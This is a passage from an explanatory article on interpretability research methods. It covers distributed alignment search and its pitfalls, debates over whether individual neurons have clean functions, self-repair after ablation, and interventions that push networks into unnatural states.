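The two groups also disagree about whether the search in layer 8 found anything. Its direction switched the answer in only 4.2% of cases, although the model does the task correctly more than 90% of the time. Wu and colleagues treat such a low score as a failed search. They point out that a patch can remove half of a preference without changing any answers, for example by lowering the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25%. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components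 often contribute to the same task. If patching each of three components removed half of the preference, patching all three would reverse it.

Wu and colleagues have a strong objection to the experiment on facts. In that experiment, the researchers searched for a direction using a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. The direction only had to make the model return the source's answer, so its success is weak evidence about how the model recalls facts in general.

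The disagreement has since narrowed. Atticus Geiger, who had signed the reply, co-authored the conference version of the paper by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024). The two sides still dispute the name "illusion", but their practical advice is compatible. Researchers should train a direction on many examples and test it on others, check what happens when they patch the whole component, and look for evidence of how the rest of the network uses the direction. The last check matters because a patch can put the network into a state it never normally enters, such as (0, 1) in the two-unit example.

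### A map that fits any algorithm

Distributed alignment search assumes that information lies along directions, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. But a network could store information in a more complicated way. For example, a point's distance from the centre of a circle does not lie along any one direction. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) cite growing evidence that networks store some things non-linearly, and ask what happens if the search is allowed to use any reversible map from activations to variables.

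They proved that the search can then always succeed. Given an algorithm that solves a task and a network that solves it too, there is a map under which the algorithm passes every interchange intervention. Méloux and colleagues had found that many explanations can fit one network, and this theorem extends the problem to every algorithm with a compatible order of steps. It makes a few other assumptions, which Sutter and colleagues consider reasonable:

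- The possible inputs form a list, even if the list is endless.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.

In the network that adds three numbers, every input leaves different activations, so the activations identify the input. A map with no limits can therefore work as a lookup table that finds the input from its activations and labels it with whatever the hypothesis requires, such as *b* + *c* = 5. After a swap, the table has to turn the new combination of labels back into activations. It can list activations that make the network give the predicted answer, because such activations always exist. The hypothesis then passes because of the table, whether or not the network computes *b* + *c*.

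This proves that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained flexible maps on real networks. One task was to decide whether two pairs of items agree, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. The variables for the two pairs became hard to find in the third layer with linear maps, but flexible maps scored nearly perfectly in every layer, so the apparent difference between layers came from restricting the maps to be linear. A flexible map scored more than 80% on the same task even when the network's weights were still random.

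The results for language models were more extreme. Sutter and colleagues used models from the open Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million weights, and sentences like the one about John and Mary. Their algorithm checks whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA, and then picks the other name. With flexible maps, the algorithm scored 100% on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. They scored the maps on examples kept out of training, so a map that had only memorised its training pairs would have failed.

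For the task with two pairs, the maps failed on one hypothesised algorithm, which copies the first item and does the rest in one step. It scored about 50% with every kind of map, no better than guessing. Sutter and colleagues suspect that even their flexible map was not flexible enough, since the network seems to store the first item.

If there is no limit on the map's complexity, interchange interventions can't help us choose between mechanisms, because the map can be adjusted until any of them passes. But a linear map could miss a variable that the network uses. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and say there is no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy.

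Researchers who use probes faced the same problem earlier, since a sufficiently complex probe can learn a task by itself. They proposed measuring how much a probe can memorise, reporting its accuracy together with its complexity, and preferring probes that need only a short description. These proposals did not settle the debate about probes, but researchers could also apply them to maps, and require a map to work on inputs unlike the ones used to train it.

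Random networks give a practical reason to start with linear maps. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, the most flexible map scored almost perfectly throughout training. The linear map approached a perfect score only late in training, and its progress roughly followed the model's own progress at the task. Only the linear map's score is therefore informative about what the model has learned. A useful test must be able to give a low score, and the linear map can, though this doesn't prove that the model stores everything along straight directions.

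### Are single neurons clean after all?

Much of this trouble would disappear if each unit had a clear function of its own. Researchers had largely given up on this idea by the time Anthropic (2023) described the neuron as an unnatural unit for human understanding. The standard example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders instead. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The readable copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku in the study of rhymes also used learned features. Researchers hoped these features would be the network's true parts, which superposition had hidden.

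But more than one dictionary of features can describe the same activations. In the example with three objects, the activations (0.5, 0.87) mean the picture contains a cat and a car. A dictionary with an extra entry in that direction would describe the same activations as one feature, "cat with car". Hu and colleagues cite evidence that real dictionaries have this problem, and that dictionaries trained separately on the same network can contain different features. The subspaces the features occupy vary less between training runs.

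*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argues that the field abandoned neurons by mistake. Its author, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find some of the original evidence for superposition. The essay treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

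Cammarata attributes most of the apparent confusion in what a neuron detects to "recursive generalization", in which the neuron starts by detecting one thing and adds related ones as training continues. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A researcher who saw the neuron only after training might think that the things it detects are unrelated.

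The essay also reinterprets an important piece of early evidence. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found an image model in which a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons. They interpreted this as superposition, in which later neurons would combine the dog neurons to recover the car feature. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination. If so, the spread of the car feature is like the first unit in the illusion, which varies with the feature but has no effect.

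The 90% figure is uncertain because it depends on how weak an activation has to be before the researcher ignores it, and on what counts as one job. Almost any two things are related in some way, so a researcher who accepts loose connections will find few unrelated jobs. Cammarata admits that these choices change the number and calls the whole argument a working hypothesis.

### Testing what neurons do

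Other recent studies used interventions, which rely less on a judge's assessment. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that circuits made of MLP neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. This removes one reason to prefer learned features, though it does not show that each neuron has a single function.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, studies a "mixture-of-experts" model, which sends each word to a few of its many blocks of units. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in these blocks to zero raised the model's loss by just 2.9%. The researchers also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Given only a description, a second model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron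 from random text with 95% accuracy.

Random text is an easy comparison, since most of it has nothing to do with any given neuron. A harder test was to remove a neuron and replace its strong activations with values predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could fix, which a description that merely sounded right would not have achieved. Tigges and colleagues still acknowledge that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

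Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined both what activates neurons and what they add to the model's calculation. One neuron in a version of Llama-3.1-8B is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. It promotes the word "John" in both cases, although it looks polysemantic if judged only by its inputs.

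In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is evidence against superposition because an MLP neuron always adds multiples of the same list of numbers to the residual stream, so a neuron that served two unrelated concepts would tend to add some of both whenever it was active. A single fact can still depend on many neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

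Neurons also seem useful in practice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the same researchers report that neurons chosen by their descriptions could steer a model about as well as trained methods. These neurons usually detected harmful text better than a keyword search but worse than a classifier trained on examples.

### Fewer neurons or more?

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, disputes the claim about sparsity. This new research group measured how many neurons a model must keep for each word to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%, and did so for 23 models where Tigges and colleagues had tested one. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

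The group also found that mixture-of-experts models can make neurons look more selective than they are. These models sort words before passing them to a block of units, so each neuron in the block receives only a limited range of words. In two models, a simple sorting program made neurons look almost as selective as the model's own sorting did. inneratom-ai has not yet repeated this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied.

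These results matter for how hard a network is to understand, but they do not contradict Cammarata's main claim. A model could use 286,000 neurons for a word, and each neuron could still have one clear function. The group has announced a study that will test the 90% figure directly.

Part of the disagreement may also arise because researchers are looking at different parts of the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. The residual stream has to carry what every layer adds to it, so it needs compression more. And if information were compressed everywhere, interference between facts would cause too much noise. On this view, Cammarata could be right about neurons, and researchers who patch the residual stream would still have to search for directions.

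### Finding the muscle

If neurons are mostly clean, a network is more like a frog than the city example suggests. Researchers could identify its parts before an experiment, remove or patch them one at a time, and describe what each contributes. They would no longer have to worry that their search had produced the part they were looking for. But many parts would still act together in one movement, which was also Goddard's difficulty when he sealed a whole arm in water. Patching one neuron with a clear job may do nothing when hundreds of others help recall the same fact.

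If superposition is common, the researcher is more like an anatomist who cannot see where one muscle ends and the next begins. The researcher has to draw boundaries with a method such as distributed alignment search or a sparse autoencoder, then show that they match real divisions in the network's computation. Hu and colleagues' evidence about dictionaries suggests some caution about drawing these boundaries too finely. If separate searches find the same subspace but divide it into different features, a hypothesis about the subspace is safer than one about any single feature.

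Hu and colleagues advise researchers to treat the choice of which part to intervene on as a hypothesis. The relevant part may be a single unit or a group of many. In the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, researchers could still decode an animal's task after excluding every neuron that responded selectively to it. In some artificial networks, however, changing single interpretable units has altered the behaviour.

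Researchers can test whether to intervene on whole units or on learned directions by swapping each in the same network and comparing the results. Sutter and colleagues did this with the network that compares two pairs, using the best units they could find for each variable. Swapping whole units generally worked worst, which suggests that the variables were spread across units. That network had only 16 units in each layer and had learned a single task, so the result may not hold for a large language model.

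## How can the intervention itself mislead?

The drop in Swammerdam's syringe moved furthest when he tested a frog's heart, probably because of the air he had trapped inside it. Interventions on networks can produce artefacts too. When a researcher removes part of a network, the rest can compensate, so the part looks less important than it was. An intervention can also put a network into a state that no real input would produce, and the network's behaviour in that state may reveal little about how it normally works.

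### When later parts make up the loss

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, came across compensation while studying how GPT-2 small completes the sentence about John and Mary. When they removed all three of the main "name mover" heads, which copy the right name, the model's preference for that name fell by only 5%, because other heads started copying it. Of the eight most influential of these "backup" heads, four had already behaved much like name movers before the removal, but others had not. Two, for example, had paid equal attention to both names.

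Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it learns to cope without them. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a seven-billion-weight version of DeepMind's Chinchilla language model trained without dropout.

They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output from other prompts. They compared each layer's direct effect, which is what the layer itself adds to the score of the model's preferred word, with its total effect, which is how much that score changes when later layers can respond to the replacement. After a replacement in the middle attention layers, later layers made up for about 70% of the drop in score. Part of this recovery came from a later attention layer that contributed more than before.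 The rest came from late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading word and now lowered it less.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect with single attention heads and ordinary text. They defined it as

self-repair = change in the right word's score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the right word's score and removing it lowers that score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from word to word, and removing a helpful head sometimes raised the right word's score.

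Some of this compensation involves no backup. Before a model calculates its scores, it divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. Suppose the right word has a score of 10, a head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head increases everything else by 2%. The score falls to 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a loss of 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

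### Backup or counterweight?

Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had a single explanation, but Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that it does. In one mechanism they consider, a later component starts working only when the usual signal disappears. In the other, the component is a counterweight that always opposes the signal, but less strongly when the signal is weaker. Removing the signal completely can't distinguish the two mechanisms, because the later component's contribution rises in both.

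Ahmad and colleagues therefore changed the signal by degrees. They used four language models that judge whether a statement is true, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed in a single fact. In every model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues set these neurons to a series of "doses". A dose of 1 is the neuron's normal activation, −1 is its activation for the other statement in the pair, and 0 is halfway between. A standby component should contribute the same amount until the dose falls below some level, and then contribute more. For a counterweight, the contribution should follow a straight line:

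contribution to the verdict = baseline + slope × dose

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later components and found that 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of those, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the signal. They fitted the lines using three doses, then used the lines to predict the results at two new doses in between. The median error was 9% of the range of a component's response.

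This is good evidence against a sudden switch, at least in these components. It is weaker evidence against backup in general, because a backup that grew steadily as the signal faded would also produce a straight line. The study covers one task, and its components promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. Ahmad and colleagues also tested ten heads from the circuit that Wang's group found, and the seven that followed a straight line were all counterweights.

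The dose scale also shows why setting activations to zero can mislead. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 for a true statement and 4 for its false partner. The halfway point is 5, so an activation of zero is a dose of −5. A researcher who meant to remove the signal would have reversed it and made it five times as strong. If the activations had been 1 and −1, setting them to zero would have removed the signal exactly. Replacing activations with an average causes a similar problem when the average is far from a pair's halfway point.

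Layers may also counteract each other in normal running. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven families of language models, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer wrote. When they doubled a layer's output, the next layer counteracted it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer often added something in the same direction as the missing output. These responses come partly from the opposition already present in normal running, although they look like compensation for the intervention. That opposition cannot explain the backup heads in GPT-2 small, because the GPT-2 models did not show this pattern.

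### How to detect compensation

The simplest control is to compare a component's direct effect with its total effect, as McGrath and colleagues did. If the direct effect is large and the total effect is small, something later in the network has probably compensated. The comparison reveals little about components that work entirely through others, since they have no direct effect. It also doesn't settle how to describe a component whose removal changes nothing because others take over, which one can reasonably call either important or dispensable.

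A researcher can prevent compensation by holding all later components at their original activations. Rushing and Nanda suggest a milder version: freezing only the number that rescales the residual stream. If the apparent repair disappears, the rescaling was responsible, but if some remains, the test does not show what caused the rest.

Another control is to remove the suspected backup as well. *Methods matter*, a review of brain research, reports that in animals, permanent damage to either of two areas that control rapid eye movements causes only temporary difficulty, while damage to both causes lasting difficulty.

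Joint removal works only if the researcher knows which parts to remove together. The circuit that Wang and colleagues described has 26 heads, which can form about 67 million subsets. They could test only a few, each time removing the same heads from the circuit and the whole model and comparing the two. When they chose subsets at random, the circuit and the model behaved similarly, which made their description of the circuit look more complete than it was. But a search for the worst case found subsets for which the two differed by up to 87% of the model's original preference for the right name.

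### The song that came back

Animal experiments show that an intervention can also make a part look more important than it is. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) reports that zebra finches' song failed during sudden silencing of Nif, a brain area that sends signals to HVC, which helps control song. When Nif was permanently damaged instead, song recovered. The paper reports the same contrast for learned movements in rats after silencing or destruction of the motor cortex.

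*Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits with reversible neural activity* points out that recovery alone could mean either that the damaged area was never directly involved or that another area learned to compensate for it. Otchy and colleagues therefore examined HVC. Silencing Nif disturbed HVC at once, and after permanent damage to Nif, this disturbance faded over several days as the song returned. The birds had lost their song because HVC was not working properly.

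A mechanism may remain altered after behaviour returns to normal. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently muted many of the inhibitory neurons in HVC. The birds' song took 30 to 90 days to recover, and some of the activity in HVC was still abnormal afterwards.

A network with fixed weights has no such recovery period, because any compensation happens within the same run. Further training can change how much it compensates, though. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that self-repair for one of the name movers increased as researchers trained the model on sentences like the one about John and Mary. An intervention can still disrupt a network the way sudden silencing disrupted the birds, because the later layers were trained on the states that earlier layers normally produce, and the intervention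 can give them different ones.

### States that no input produces

Even a patch made entirely from natural activations can produce an unnatural state. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show this with two units in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural states for some class fill a disc of radius 1 around (0, 0). The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge. Patching the first unit's value from (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. They prove that this can happen with almost any shape, except a box whose sides are parallel to the units' axes.

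They also tested three common methods on real networks, including a version of distributed alignment search, and found that each moved the network's states away from the natural ones. The experiments may still be sound, because the difference is sometimes harmless. For example, if later layers respond only to whether a number is positive, a patch that raises it from 2 to an unusual 5 has no effect on them.

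Harm is more likely when the unnatural state activates a part of the network that is normally inactive. Grant and colleagues built a small example in which a network chooses class A if any of its three units is active, and class B otherwise. Each class has two kinds of input. To turn B into A, the researcher takes the average state for A, subtracts the average state for B, and adds the difference to each B input:

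| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A, second kind | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B, either kind | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, first kind, with the difference added | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B, second kind, with the difference added | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The intervention works both times, but for the first kind of B input it works through unit 3, which is never active for a natural input. Someone who looked only at the answers would miss this and conclude that they had found how the network represents A. The subspace illusion involved a similar route through a unit that was normally always 0.

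An intervention can also cause changes that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extended the network so that a signal from elsewhere could make it choose a third class, C. For natural inputs, a signal below 1 never makes the network choose C, but after the intervention that activates unit 3, any signal above 0.75 does. A researcher who tested only signals below 0.75 would see the expected answer every time and miss the side effect.

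Strong interventions carry more of this risk, and Grant and colleagues note that researchers sometimes multiply a feature's activation by as much as 15. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a small change often has little effect because the next layer partly cancels it. This compensation may be one reason researchers need such large multipliers. If so, strengthening an intervention to overcome compensation also moves the network further from its natural states.

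### Staying close to natural states

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to distributed alignment search. The penalty grows with the distance between the patched state and the average of natural states that have the values the patch is supposed to produce. In an artificial task with ten classes, training with this penalty alone reduced divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, while interchange intervention accuracy stayed above 99%. The resulting directions also worked better on classes left out of the search. In a language model with seven billion weights, adding a small penalty to the usual search reduced divergence without reducing accuracy.

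However, the average of several natural states isn't necessarily natural. In the example with three units, the average of the two kinds of A input activates none of them, so the network would classify it as B. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that reducing the distance does not guarantee that an intervention avoids unused pathways, and that they have no general way to tell which divergences are harmful.

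A simpler precaution is to choose the other input well. Zhang and Nanda recommended swapping in a real name instead of adding random noise. Their measurements showed that noise disrupted the mechanism as well as removing the information, which helps explain the recommendation. On normal sentences, the name movers gave an average of 58% of their attention to the right name. After a swap, these heads followed the swapped names and otherwise behaved as before. With noise, they divided their attention, giving 26% to one name and 21% to the other. Restoring the heads that normally guide the name movers fully recovered the model's preference after a swap, but only about half of it after noise.

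Which word is altered also matters. Altering the second "John" missed most of the name movers, but altering the first mention of each name revealed all three in almost every version of the method. The experiments traced different information, so neither result is wrong. Patching several layers at once also gave a peak 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the effects of patching each layer separately. A high peak for a group of layers is therefore not evidence that any one of them is important.

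A probability that starts near zero can also hide a component that lowers it. After the names were swapped, the original right name had an average probability of only 0.03. One head that works against that name lowered the probability by 0.022, too little to meet Zhang and Nanda's threshold, although the difference in scores revealed the head clearly.

### Controls for abnormal states

If a result depends on an unnatural state, it may change when the researcher disturbs the network in another way. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) compares two ways of removing an attention head. One sets the head's output to zero and lets everything afterwards respond. The other also sets it to zero but keeps every head's attention weights as they were in a normal run. The results were similar, so they did not depend on how later heads redirected their attention. But because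 both methods set the output to zero, their agreement cannot rule out an error caused by doing so.

Researchers can also check whether damaging any similar component would have had the same effect. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) studies heads that seem to help a model interpret ambiguous words. As a baseline, it removes other heads from the same layer whose attention to the helpful context had not increased as the model improved. If both removals did equal harm, the original heads would not be special. A larger effect from removing the original heads would show that they matter more, but not what they do. Silencing Nif in the songbirds could have passed a test like this, because it had a specific effect on HVC.

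Choosing components at random is useful when nobody knows which ones would make a fair comparison. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how language models recover from corrupted text, removes random sets of four, six or eight heads from layers with eight heads each, with three draws for each size. There are 70 ways to choose four heads out of eight, so three draws give some idea of the typical effect but could easily miss an important combination.

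The most direct control is to record what happens after the intervention, as Otchy and colleagues did in HVC. In the example with three units, recording unit 3 would have revealed the problem. In a large network, a researcher can compare each later unit's activation with its range on ordinary inputs and flag any that fall outside it. This would still miss an unnatural combination of activations that are each normal on their own, such as the patched state (1, 1).
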